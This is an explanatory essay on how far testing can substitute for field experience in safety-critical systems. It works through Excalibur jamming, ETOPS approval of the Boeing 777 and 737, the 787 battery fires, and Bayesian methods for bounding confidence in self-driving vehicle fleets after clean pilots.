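An opponent watches how a system performs and looks for ways to defeat it. The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* reports that Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell, quickly became the Ukrainian military's weapon of choice after the first deliveries in March 2022, but that by March 2023 Russian jamming was making shells miss. In a statement to Congress, quoted in *Russia's Jamming of American Weapons in Ukraine*, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the shell's success rate fell from 70 percent to 6 percent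 in six weeks. The accounts seem to differ on how long the decline took, but both attribute it to jamming.

A senior US defence official told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some guided weapons. Testers could therefore have jammed the shell on a test range and might have found a weakness, but they could not have learned which methods Russia would adopt after seeing the shell in action, or how soon. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) recommends that the Pentagon continuously test its systems and assess its adversaries, because much of what it learns about a system's performance comes after formal testing ends.

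### Weaknesses of field data

Field feedback also has serious weaknesses. People often don't report what they know. The factory staff had seen yellow boards for years without mentioning them, and an operator who finds a workaround may never complain. When people do complain, they usually describe only a symptom. Von Hippel and Tyre found that factory staff typically reported that a machine stopped working under certain conditions and asked the developers to fix it. Engineers had to go to the factory to discover that the boards were yellow. Tyre and von Hippel later argued in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (1997) that different settings contain different clues to a problem, so engineers may need to look in more than one place.

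A system can also influence the data that people use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A sepsis alert might prompt a doctor to order them, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis that doctors never treated did not count. The hospitals had already been using alerts from an old model, and recorded sepsis rates stayed the same after the new one arrived, which Wong and colleagues found somewhat reassuring. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

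The result may also depend on how analysts process the data. Tuttle and colleagues tested the revised sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays and obtained an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The first method ignores many false alarms. It also favours the model because patients without sepsis tend to leave hospital sooner, so there is less time for a false alarm. The second method is closer to what doctors experience, though its result depends on how far ahead the model is supposed to predict.

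Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell what caused a reported harm. *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviews 24 studies that companies had to carry out after their drugs were approved, none of which had a comparison group. In one, 40 percent of patients had some adverse event, but that figure doesn't show how many would have become ill without the drug. Field use also added little to what was known about how well the drugs worked, since none of the 22 studies that measured this found a result significantly different from the earlier controlled trials.

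Field evidence can also arrive too late. With a median of 4.2 years before the first safety event, doctors can prescribe a drug for years without knowing about the risk. If a failure is rare and severe, waiting for field feedback means waiting for an accident. The National Research Council's 2006 report therefore recommends testing early and under extreme conditions, when engineers can still change a design cheaply. Testing at extremes where a system can barely cope also makes its performance in milder conditions easier to estimate, because engineers can interpolate between measurements instead of extrapolating from them.

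### Which failures belong to which method

Deliberate tests are the best way to find severe failures that occur under conditions engineers can name and reproduce, such as a bird strike or the loss of a GPS signal. Ordinary use may not produce those conditions for years, and when it does, people may die. A test can also isolate a cause, because the tester changes one thing at a time.

A short trial in real surroundings is better at finding mistakes about the operating profile and interactions that the laboratory left out. Von Hippel and Tyre found that most mismatches between the machines and the existing factory showed up within a month of installation. A more realistic laboratory could have found some of them sooner, but copying every detail of a factory may cost more than fixing a robot arm that drops a few chips. That comparison changes when a failure could kill someone, and von Hippel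 and Tyre note that designers of nuclear power plants invest heavily in anticipating problems.

It takes many users to reveal rare side effects and time to reveal wear, although accelerated tests can find some kinds of wear early. Other failures arise because users, neighbouring systems or opponents change after release. The information needed to find these failures doesn't exist at release, so the product needs monitoring throughout its life.

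Stress tests and short trials are likely to miss failures that are severe, rare and unforeseen, so developers also need to watch for near misses and limit how many people are at risk while they learn.

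## Can tests replace field experience? The case of twin-engine airliners

Regulators sometimes let a manufacturer offer tests in place of field experience. One well-documented case is ETOPS, the rules for flying two-engine airliners far from any airport. US regulators first required years of service and later accepted a programme of tests instead, so we can compare the performance expected from the tests with what happened in use.

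### Earning distance with service hours

If one engine fails on a twin-engine airliner, the plane has to reach an airport on the other. In 1953 US regulators therefore barred two-engine aircraft from routes that took them more than 60 minutes from an airport at single-engine speed. The rule was sensible for the piston engines of the time. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) reports that these engines failed about once every 4,000 flight hours, and that a fleet of 200 aircraft could expect a double engine failure every 16 years.

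Jet engines were far more reliable, and manufacturers asked for longer limits. In 1977 the FAA allowed 75 minutes on some Caribbean routes, where the weather was mild and airports were plentiful. Lynn Helms, who ran the FAA in the early 1980s, had told Boeing it would be "a cold day in hell" before twins flew long ocean routes. He worried less that the remaining engine would stop than that it couldn't power the aircraft's other systems, including the de-icing. Boeing reportedly won him over by adding more sources of electricity and equipment to suppress fires in the cargo hold. The FAA allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

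Under the 1988 rules, approval for 180 minutes depended on a record of service. The world fleet with a given combination of airframe and engine had to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours (a twin-engine aircraft logs two for each hour it flies). The rate of in-flight engine shutdowns could be no higher than 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000. Each airline also first had to fly the aircraft for a year under the 120-minute limit.

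If one engine stops three hours from an airport, and engines shut down at the limit of 0.00002 per hour, the other has a 3 × 0.00002 chance of stopping on the way there, or about 1 in 17,000. Either engine may stop first, so the rate of double failures is 2 × 0.00002 × 0.00006, or 2.4 per billion flight hours. That is close to aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, even though the calculation assumes that the aircraft is always three hours from an airport. It also assumes that the engines fail independently.

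The requirement of 250,000 engine-hours suits this limit fairly well. An engine type at the limit would average five shutdowns in that time, so a much worse one would stand out. One shutdown or none would give 95 percent confidence that the rate was below the limit.

### The 777's problem

In 1990 Boeing launched the 777, a large twin-engine aircraft with a range of 7,500 nautical miles. The 1988 rules would have largely confined it to domestic routes until the fleet had flown the required 250,000 engine-hours, which would take thirty aircraft flying ten hours a day about 14 months. An airline would also have to operate the 777 for two years before flying it up to 180 minutes from an airport. The rival MD-11 had three engines and the A340 had four, so they could cross the Pacific from the day of delivery. Engine makers were under the same pressure, and Pratt & Whitney lost a sale to Qantas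 because its engine did not yet have enough hours.

The 777's circular dependency was milder than a self-driving car's, since the aircraft could safely build up flight hours close to airports. But airlines had little reason to buy a long-range aircraft for short routes. Short routes also differ from the ocean crossings the 777 would make, with more take-offs and fewer long, cold cruises.

### What Boeing offered instead

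Boeing proposed 180-minute approval for the 777 from its first day in service, an arrangement called early ETOPS. The FAA agreed in 1994 but set conditions with five elements, which together were meant to make up for the lack of service experience.

The first was design. Earlier rules had required only that an engine shutdown not endanger the flight, but Boeing now had to design the engines and their supporting systems to avoid shutdowns altogether. It set a maximum shutdown rate and allotted each component a share of it. Boeing also had to review the faults that had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft, and show that they would not recur on the 777.

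An engine of each type then ran 3,000 cycles on the ground, each representing one flight. Each combination of airframe and engine also flew a 1,000-cycle programme and made eight three-hour diversions on a single engine. Those eight diversions took 24 hours, as much diversion time as the whole Boeing 767 fleet had accumulated in its first five years of ETOPS. Norris reported in *Flight International*, shortly before the 777 entered service, that United Airlines flew 90 of the cycles as a simulated airline operation.

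Boeing counted flights instead of hours because engines fail most often near the ground. According to a review that the FAA published in the Federal Register (2003), engines shut down at 6 to 16 times the average rate during take-off and 2.5 to 4.5 times the average rate during climb. Repeated take-offs therefore work as an accelerated test. Boeing's data also suggested that 95 percent of significant new kinds of engine failure appeared within the first 3,000 cycles.

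The fourth element required failures during flight testing to be no worse, in type or frequency, than those expected of aircraft that already had 180-minute approval. Finally, Boeing had to report and fix problems promptly, both during development and after the 777 entered service.

All this took a lot of time and money. Early ETOPS added nine months to certification, and DeSantis reports that the 777 required 120,000 hours of FAA staff time, about three times as much as any other aircraft. Boeing also built a $370 million laboratory to test the aircraft's systems together.

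Even so, the tests were far too short to measure the shutdown rate. By 1995 the 777 test fleet had flown a little over 3,000 hours, or about 6,000 engine-hours. An engine with a shutdown rate ten times the limit would have had about a 30 percent chance of running that long without a shutdown. The FAA knew this, and it expected the tests to expose a bad design while relying on the other elements to make a good one likely.

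### The objections

Pilots and passenger groups doubted that this was enough. Richard Livingston, a former FAA official who chaired an association of airline passengers, said that "no amount of testing can take the place of real life". Gary Wagner, an Air Canada pilot, asked whether anyone wanted to fly a brand-new aircraft to the edge of its abilities. Bob Reich, a United first officer who followed the issue for the Air Line Pilots Association, called the plan "a pure marketing ploy", but expected the extra scrutiny to make the 777 a far better aircraft.

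Airbus also opposed the plan. It was selling the four-engine A340, which didn't need ETOPS approval, so its commercial reason for opposing early ETOPS was as strong as Boeing's for seeking it.

Past attempts gave the sceptics some support. Two engine makers had already asked the FAA for early approval, and neither succeeded. Both engines fell short of expectations, even though one had a very low shutdown rate at first.

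The FAA found a more encouraging precedent in the twin-engine Airbus A320. Four months after the aircraft entered service, its engines had a shutdown rate of 0.14 per 1,000 hours, seven times the 180-minute limit. A single shutdown in about 7,000 engine-hours is enough to produce that figure. The fleet had only two shutdowns in its first two years, and the rate fell below 0.02 once the first dropped out of the 12-month average. The FAA concluded that the engine had been reliable from the start and the early figure was misleading.

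European regulators were more cautious. They offered the 777 only 120 minutes at first, and wanted 20,000 engine-hours of service before allowing 180 minutes with Pratt & Whitney or Rolls-Royce engines. They wanted 50,000 for the General Electric version, because its engine was not derived from an existing one. United, the first airline to fly the 777, had full US approval but kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to satisfy its pilots.

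### The 777 in service

The 777 did well by the FAA's chosen measure, the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. None of its three engine types had an in-flight shutdown for at least a year after entering service. Their shutdown rates later peaked at 0.018 per 1,000 hours for Pratt & Whitney, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce and 0.021 for General Electric. The General Electric rate exceeded the limit for one month.

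These rates understate how many things went wrong. The FAA's review in the Federal Register lists 24 engine problems from the early years, but labels only eight as in-flight shutdowns. In August 1996 a crew shut down an engine that was losing oil pressure because someone had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line. The same mistake caused another shutdown six weeks later. In November 1996 another crew saw an oil-pressure warning just after landing, and mechanics found that the shaft driving the oil pump had sheared. If the shaft had sheared over the ocean, the crew would probably have lost the engine.

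The FAA concluded that the 3,000-cycle tests could have revealed most of these early kinds of failure. Inspectors who took the engines apart after the tests saw some of the warning signs but classed them as minor deviations from normal. Von Hippel and Tyre's machine designers similarly often had the relevant facts but did not realise that they mattered. In 2003 the FAA made a full teardown compulsory and required manufacturers to work out whether anything abnormal could lead to a shutdown in service.

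The FAA also changed the purpose of the flight programme. Only 91 of the 1,000 cycles had lasted two hours or more, so the programme had provided little evidence about faults that develop during a long cruise, such as trapped water freezing. The FAA dropped the 1,000-cycle requirement and asked for long flights, diversions and repeated exposure to humid weather followed by hours in the cold. It now called the programme a demonstration of capability rather than reliability.

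### A clean test that misled

A new generation of the Boeing 737, a smaller aircraft than the 777, gives the best evidence of how little a test proves when it finds no problems. Boeing carried out most of the 777 test programme on it, including the 3,000-cycle engine test, but left out the 1,000-cycle flights. The FAA agreed to consider 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine-hours of service instead of the usual 250,000. The tests revealed no significant design problems with the engines, and in April 1998 the fleet reached 15,000 hours without a shutdown.

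The first shutdown came on 9 May, after about 30,000 engine-hours, while the FAA was still considering the application. There were five more by the end of July. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the 120-minute limit of 0.05. The six shutdowns had three causes, and Boeing was selling the aircraft so quickly that new problems appeared faster than engineers could fix the old ones. The FAA approved the application about a year after the aircraft entered service, when the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours and a shutdown rate of 0.020.

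The 15,000 hours were weak evidence, because an engine with a true rate of 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have about a 28 percent chance of running that long without one. The FAA also doubted that the missing 1,000-cycle programme would have helped, since the fleet had flown far more than 1,000 cycles before anything went wrong. It concluded that a lack of failures in testing does not show that an aircraft is ready, though serious failures may show that it is not.

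The FAA nevertheless kept early ETOPS. It argued that the tests only had to make an aircraft reliable enough for regulators to manage the remaining problems in service, using the compulsory reports. This worked for the 777, whose fleet was relatively small. The FAA believed it would also have worked for the 737, because the reports identified the faults in time for the agency to order repairs or withdraw approval. That is plausible but untested, because the shutdowns began before the 737 received that approval.

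So the tests ended the waiting period, while the FAA still relied on field feedback to find what the tests had missed. Livingston was right that testing could not replace daily use, but the 777 could get that use on ocean routes because a crew that lost one engine still had another.

On 17 March 2003, the crew of a United 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles shut down an engine over the Pacific after a bearing failed. They flew on the other engine for 177 minutes, just under the 180-minute limit, and landed safely in Hawaii.

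### Today's exchange rate

In 2007 the FAA turned its ETOPS policies into general regulations. Two-engine ETOPS flights had grown from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate had fallen to less than half its 1980s level (FAA, 2007). *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to the Code of Federal Regulations' design rules for large aircraft, now gives manufacturers of two-engine aircraft three routes to approval.

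| Route | Service by the world fleet | Main tests and other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Service experience | 250,000 engine-hours, with a shutdown rate within the limit | A review of every shutdown and its cause; a flight test of diversions with one engine out and other serious failures |
| Early ETOPS | None | A review of faults on earlier aircraft; a long engine test followed by complete disassembly; demonstration flights with diversions of maximum length; problem tracking |
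| Combined | 15,000 engine-hours | The early ETOPS requirements without the demonstration flights, plus the flight test from the service route |

The table shows how much service experience testing can replace. A manufacturer that does everything in the early programme except the demonstration flights needs 235,000 fewer engine-hours in service. The demonstration flights replace the remaining 15,000, as well as a shorter flight test.

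Regulators set these figures by judgement, with little statistical basis. By the 3/p rule, 15,000 engine-hours without a shutdown rule out only rates above 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, which is ten times the 180-minute limit. The new 737 had also met the 15,000-hour figure just before its engines began to fail. Service hours also provide a different kind of evidence from tests and design reviews, because they count shutdowns from every cause, while tests and reviews work best on causes that engineers already know.

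The rules let regulators act if an approved engine proves less reliable than expected. The FAA tracks each approved engine's shutdown rate across the world fleet. If the rate rises above the target, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the approval.

### The 787's batteries

Boeing's next all-new airliner, the 787, entered service in 2011 with 180-minute approval. To save weight, Boeing gave it large lithium-ion batteries, which no earlier Boeing airliner had used. On 7 January 2013 one of them caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston. Nine days later another overheated in flight over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Regulators grounded the entire fleet of 50 aircraft for about three months.

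The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Boston fire. Its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), compares the two events with Boeing's prediction that a battery cell would vent, or release its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

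The prediction failed because Boeing had assumed that a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells would make only that cell vent, without a fire. In Boston, a short circuit overheated one cell, and the heat spread to the other seven. In its safety assessment, Boeing had identified overcharging as the only known way for a battery to catch fire, and it had added protections intended to make overcharging a one-in-a-billion event.

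Boeing had based its view of short circuits on a November 2006 test in which the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail into a cell. But the test battery differed from the final design, and GS Yuasa did not test it under the harshest conditions it could face in service. The FAA had noted in 2006 that lithium-ion batteries were especially prone to runaway heating. It set nine special requirements for the 787's batteries, but its engineers did not ask for a test of whether the heating could spread.

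Later tests revealed further weaknesses. When the NTSB and a testing company simulated the heavy current needed to start the aircraft's auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, one cell reached 157 °C near a riveted joint. The battery's approved maximum was 70 °C, but its sensors did not detect the excess. Even the approved maximum was too high, since the cells began to heat themselves at 62 °C.

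Stress-testing the final battery in the cold and at its highest current might therefore have revealed some of these problems before release. There were also possible warnings from the field. In the months before the fire, All Nippon Airways had replaced ten 787 batteries, five of them main batteries with an unexpectedly low charge. Their faults may have been unrelated, but they were the kind of leading indicator that the 777's reporting system was meant to collect.

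### Why engines were easier to test than batteries

DeSantis argues that early ETOPS worked because new jet engines had entered service many times before. Engineers had decades of records on how such engines fail, so they could choose tests that reproduced the usual causes. The 777's tests therefore partly reused field experience from older aircraft. That experience did not cover the 787's new technology, such as its large lithium-ion batteries, for which Boeing had no comparable record on airliners.

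Engine failures also suited accelerated testing because many of them occur around take-off and within the first few thousand flights. The battery's short circuits had no such pattern. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's inspections could not reliably detect manufacturing defects that might cause a short circuit, so testing a sound battery would have provided little evidence about the next one produced.

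The most important difference was that a twin-engine aircraft can survive the loss of one engine, so when tests miss a problem, regulators can count the resulting shutdowns and learn from them before an aircraft is lost. The shutdown limit offers little protection against causes that can affect both engines at once, such as ice in the fuel system, which made a 777 crash just short of a Heathrow runway in 2008. DeSantis writes that no flight has been lost to a danger that ETOPS was meant to address, but excludes this crash because the aircraft was landing.

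The original 787 battery had no safeguard comparable to a second engine, so a fire in one cell could spread to the rest and fill the cabin with smoke. Boeing's redesign separated the cells better and put the battery in a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. The 787s returned to service in April 2013, before investigators knew why the cells had failed, because the enclosure was supposed to protect the aircraft even if every cell overheated.

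## How much confidence does a safe pilot justify?

Regulators largely relied on judgement when they decided how many engine-hours an airliner needed before it could fly far from an airport. Developers of self-driving vehicles face a similar decision after a pilot deployment. If five vehicles have run for two years without an accident, that is some evidence of safety, but it is hard to say whether it justifies expanding the fleet to fifty vehicles or five thousand.

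Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how to calculate how much confidence a safe pilot justifies. In bootstrapping, a little confidence justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, it justifies more confidence and then more operation. Their method estimates only the chance of getting through the next stage without an accident, so it doesn't require the enormous distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated for proving that the accident rate is below some tiny figure.

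### From a clean pilot to a forecast

The calculation comes from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013). Before the pilot, the developer estimates the probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault. A system without such a fault will never cause an accident through its design. With probability 1 − P, the system has a fault that causes an accident with unknown probability q on each trial, such as a trip.

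Suppose the pilot consists of T trials and all of them pass without an accident. A faulty system would manage this with probability (1 − q)^T, which we can call x. The next stage is k times as long as the pilot, so a faulty system would get through both with probability x^(k+1). Given the clean pilot, the chance that the next kT trials also pass without an accident is

[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

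The chance that the next stage is clean, given a clean pilot, is the chance that both are clean divided by the chance that the pilot is clean.

Nobody knows x because nobody knows how bad the fault would be, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest result. If P is 0.9 and k is 5, the formula gives 0.989 when x is 0.1, 0.949 when x is 0.5, 0.940 when x is 0.7 and 0.963 when x is 0.9. The lowest value is about 0.94, close to x = 0.7, so the developer can claim at least a 94 percent chance of no accident over the next stage.

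The worst case is a moderate fault, because a very bad one would probably have shown up in the pilot and a very mild one would probably not cause an accident in the next stage. If the pilot had 1,000 trips, x = 0.7 corresponds to a fault that causes an accident about once in 2,800 trips. A system with that fault has a 70 percent chance of a clean pilot but only a 17 percent chance of completing the next 5,000 trips without an accident. The clean pilot lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10 percent to 7.2 percent, which leaves a 6 percent chance of an accident in the next stage.

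Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other set of beliefs about q, given the same P, produces a lower answer. Beliefs that look cautious can lead to a less cautious answer. For example, an assessor might treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so that a faulty system would crash on half its trips on average. A few clean trips would then rule out almost all of those values. In the example above, the assessor would put the chance of an accident in the next 5,000 trips at about 1 in 11,000 instead of 6 in 100.

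### The confidence horizon

The same formula gives the confidence horizon for any required probability of no accident. In the example, a developer that requires 94 percent has a horizon five times as long as its past operation. The table shows the values of P that Bishop and colleagues calculated a developer needs for horizons of different lengths.

| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | P needed for a 90% chance of no accident | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
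|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

A safe pilot helps most with short forecasts. Suppose a developer initially gave its system only an even chance of being free of dangerous faults. After the pilot, the developer can be 95 percent sure that a further stage one-fifth as long will also be safe. To be 95 percent sure about a stage 100 times as long as the pilot, the developer must have been almost 95 percent sure before the pilot that the system was free of such faults, so the pilot adds very little confidence.

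### Why growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of operation, such as vehicle-months, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. If the fleet stays the same size and k is 5, one clean year justifies five more years of operation.

If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate from the start, the fleet grows in proportion to the time t, and its total operation grows in proportion to t². The total reaches k + 1 times its present value when t reaches √(k + 1) times its present value, so the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the period already completed. For k = 5, the multiplier falls from 5 to about 1.45, so one clean year justifies confidence in about 17 more months. The production rate doesn't matter as long as it is constant.

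Bishop and colleagues work through an example of vehicles built for a restricted site, such as a mine. The developer has a P of 0.92 and wants a 95 percent chance of no accident, so k is 5. Five pilot vehicles run for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, which gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. Those five vehicles would take ten years to reach it. But at month 24 the factory starts to deliver ten new vehicles a month. The fleet then runs for 15 vehicle-months in the first month, 25 in the second and 105 in the tenth, so it reaches the 600 in ten months.

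If those ten months also pass without an accident, the fleet will have completed 720 vehicle-months and the horizon will be 3,600 vehicle-months, enough for another 18 months at the same rate of growth. A developer that finds ten months too short can expand more gradually. Bishop and colleagues find that the horizon never drops below 15.4 months if the factory delivers three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that.

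Later expansions have a similar effect. After five years of steady production, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the factory then suddenly quadruples its output, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes about three years to recover. A regulator using this method therefore has a reason to limit how fast a fleet grows, as well as the size of the first pilot.

### The same argument for new aircraft

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) use this reasoning to explain how regulators can approve aircraft software without measuring its failure rate. The industry's guidelines set 71 objectives for the most critical of four levels of software and 26 for the least critical. Nobody can show that meeting all 71 produces a particular failure rate, but Rushby and colleagues suggest that it raises P, the probability that the software has no dangerous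 faults.

An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, but perhaps only 1,000 before certification. Those test flights provide little evidence of its safety over that lifetime. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are in service. Using the mine example's figures of 0.92 and 95 percent, 1,000 clean test flights would justify 5,000 more, enough for ten aircraft to fly three times a day for about five and a half months. Those flights would then support a forecast for a larger fleet over the next six months.

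Rushby and colleagues presented this as a theory to test. They proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect to ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw, then comparing the answers with service records. A regulator would probably want more than 95 percent confidence. According to the table above, 99 percent confidence over the same horizon would require a P of 0.98.

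### Where P comes from

The forecast can be no better than the estimate of P, for which Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of evidence: the developer's record with similar products, and checks that are known to catch a high proportion of faults. But a long run without trouble doesn't prove that an earlier product was free of faults, and the new product may differ from it in some important way. Bishop and colleagues cite two systems that had faults despite expensive development. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

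A high P is most plausible for a simple subsystem, such as one that brakes a mine truck when a laser sensor detects an obstacle. Bishop and colleagues don't expect it for a car on public roads, which depends on machine learning and meets far more complicated dangers. For the car, they let the developer start from confidence that the accident rate is very low rather than zero. Over a short enough period, the two assumptions give nearly the same forecast.

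For example, a developer might be 80 percent confident that its car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and want a 90 percent chance of no accident during testing. This gives a k of 3. The developer could run one car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after, for a total of 13 vehicle-months. The horizon would then be 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 more months for the nine cars.

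Bishop and colleagues accept this approximation for the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres if each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. Cars with exactly the permitted accident rate would have a 1 percent chance of an accident over that distance, about 10 percent over 10 million kilometres, and about 50 percent over 70 million. Even a fleet that meets its target will eventually have an accident, so the method suits only the fleet's early months.

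### New places and new versions

The forecast also assumes that the chance of an accident on each trial stays the same. A summer pilot is therefore poor evidence about winter, and Bishop and colleagues note that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a later fleet will drive. Software updates can also change the chance of an accident. Mine operators may avoid changing the safety-critical software in their vehicles, but developers of self-driving cars update theirs often, and strictly speaking each update restarts the record.

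Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of its old driving record a developer can still use as evidence. They return to the developer whose prior confidence in its car reduced the road test to 69 million miles without a death. The developer has driven those miles in one city and now wants the same 95 percent confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver in a second city, or with a new version of the software.

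| Confidence that the new city or version is no more dangerous than the old | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One percent of doubt requires another 19 million miles of testing, more than a quarter of the original test. With 20 percent doubt, the developer needs more miles in the second city than it needed in the first, even though it now has more evidence. This is because it began the first test with 90 percent confidence in a very safe car, while the calculation for the second city uses only the weaker belief that conditions there are probably no worse. A developer with good independent evidence about the new version should use that evidence too.

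An extremely long clean record in the first city can even make it harder to approve the car in the second. Zhao and colleagues found that the extra distance required falls at first as the record grows, then rises. Beyond some point, the most cautious explanation of the record is that the first city is exceptionally safe for the car, so the record is little evidence of how safe the car would be in the second.

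A similar difficulty can arise within one city, because successive trips are not fully independent. A month of dry weather may make every trip easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if a cautious assessor allows for this, their confidence eventually falls as a run without failures gets longer, because the run may only reflect a long spell of easy conditions. This is an extreme case, but it gives pilot designers a reason to spread trips across seasons, roads and times of day.

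### After the first accident

In Strigini and Povyakalo's method, one accident caused by the design destroys all confidence. It proves that the system has a fault, and the worst-case assumption is then that the fault is extremely dangerous. They defend this as realistic because when a supposedly faultless product fails, the maker normally withdraws it and looks for the cause.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows when confidence can recover. No number of later successes is enough unless the assessor had good reason, before the system ran, to think that its failure rate might be very low but not zero. In one example, an assessor who wants 99 percent confidence that a system will handle its next 46 tasks must first observe 46,861 tasks if none fails, or 52,320 if one does. A conventional calculation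 that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires only 4,602 and 9,229, respectively.

A developer might prefer to repair the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair has not improved reliability.

For very rare accidents, the setback can be much larger. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, one death would raise the developer's original requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.5 billion. In Kalra and Paddock's simpler calculation, it adds only about 60 percent to the distance. The results differ because Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that a safe car causes as few as one death per quadrillion miles. A death in such a car would be so unlikely that, if one occurs, it is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

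### Missing details in the records

To interpret a failure, the assessor also needs to know what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry out its plan or intervenes, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The monitor can err by intervening when the plan is safe or by failing to intervene when the plan is dangerous. A detailed record shows which mistake occurred, while a coarse one shows only that the monitor was wrong.

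If the monitor has made no mistakes, both records justify the same confidence, but after one mistake they can lead to very different conclusions. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor with the coarse record would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence, while an assessor with the detailed record would need about 10 trillion. If the latter had no prior evidence that each kind of mistake occurs at some minimum rate, no finite number would be enough.

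An assessor who doesn't know which of the two mistakes the monitor made can end up more confident in it than one who does. The evidence before the pilot may have left open the possibility that a good monitor almost never makes one of these mistakes. If the monitor then makes that mistake, this is strong evidence that it isn't good, but only an assessor who knows which mistake occurred can take it into account.

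Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with a coarse record repeat the calculation for every combination of mistakes that could have produced it, then use the lowest confidence that results. These numbers are illustrative and far beyond what a pilot would collect. Still, they give developers a reason to record the details from the first day, because developers can't tell from a clean record that anything is missing.

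### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, one of the two engineers who gave the account of circular dependency at the start, thinks that miles driven without incident are the wrong basis for expansion. In a talk to safety engineers, *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that continuing to test because nothing has gone wrong yet puts other road users at undue risk. He makes the same objection to phased deployment and to arguments that a system is "probably perfect", which is close to what P measures. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that "safety testing" without a human driver in the car is itself unsafe.

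A pilot without a death is, by itself, weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe for other road users. Suppose five cars each drive 6,000 miles a month for two years, or 720,000 miles in total. If such cars killed someone every 2 million miles on average, they would still have about a 70 percent chance of completing the pilot without a death. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, they would be about 46 times as deadly per mile as the average American driver. A developer that believes its cars are much safer than that must be relying on evidence from outside the pilot.

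The forecast also gives only the chance of at least one accident. It doesn't show how many accidents there would be, who would be hurt, or whether a 5 percent chance is acceptable to people who never agreed to take part. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions depend on the number of accidents and need a different calculation. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that even a net reduction in harm compared with human drivers is only a starting point. One reason, given by Koopman and Wagner, is that average harm could fall while pedestrians or other vulnerable people face greater risk.

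Bishop and colleagues could reply that they never treat clean miles as sufficient, since their method requires a justified P before the first trip. They also don't expect a high probability of zero faults for cars on public roads. The dispute is mainly about whether a developer can justify enough confidence to start, and Koopman's scepticism about that seems reasonable. The mathematics shows what follows from an 80 or 92 percent prior, but someone still has to defend that number, and a developer under pressure to launch has an incentive to choose a high one.

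### Positive Trust Balance

Koopman proposes basing each expansion on the car's safety case instead of on miles driven. His earlier paper with Wagner describes what such a case should include. Their approach, Positive Trust Balance, has four parts.

The developer first tests and simulates as much as is reasonably practicable. It must watch for anything that can make a car look better in road tests than it is, such as easy routes or software changes halfway through. A driving test like the one for humans is not enough, because human tests rely on long experience of how people's judgement matures, and we have no comparable experience with machines.

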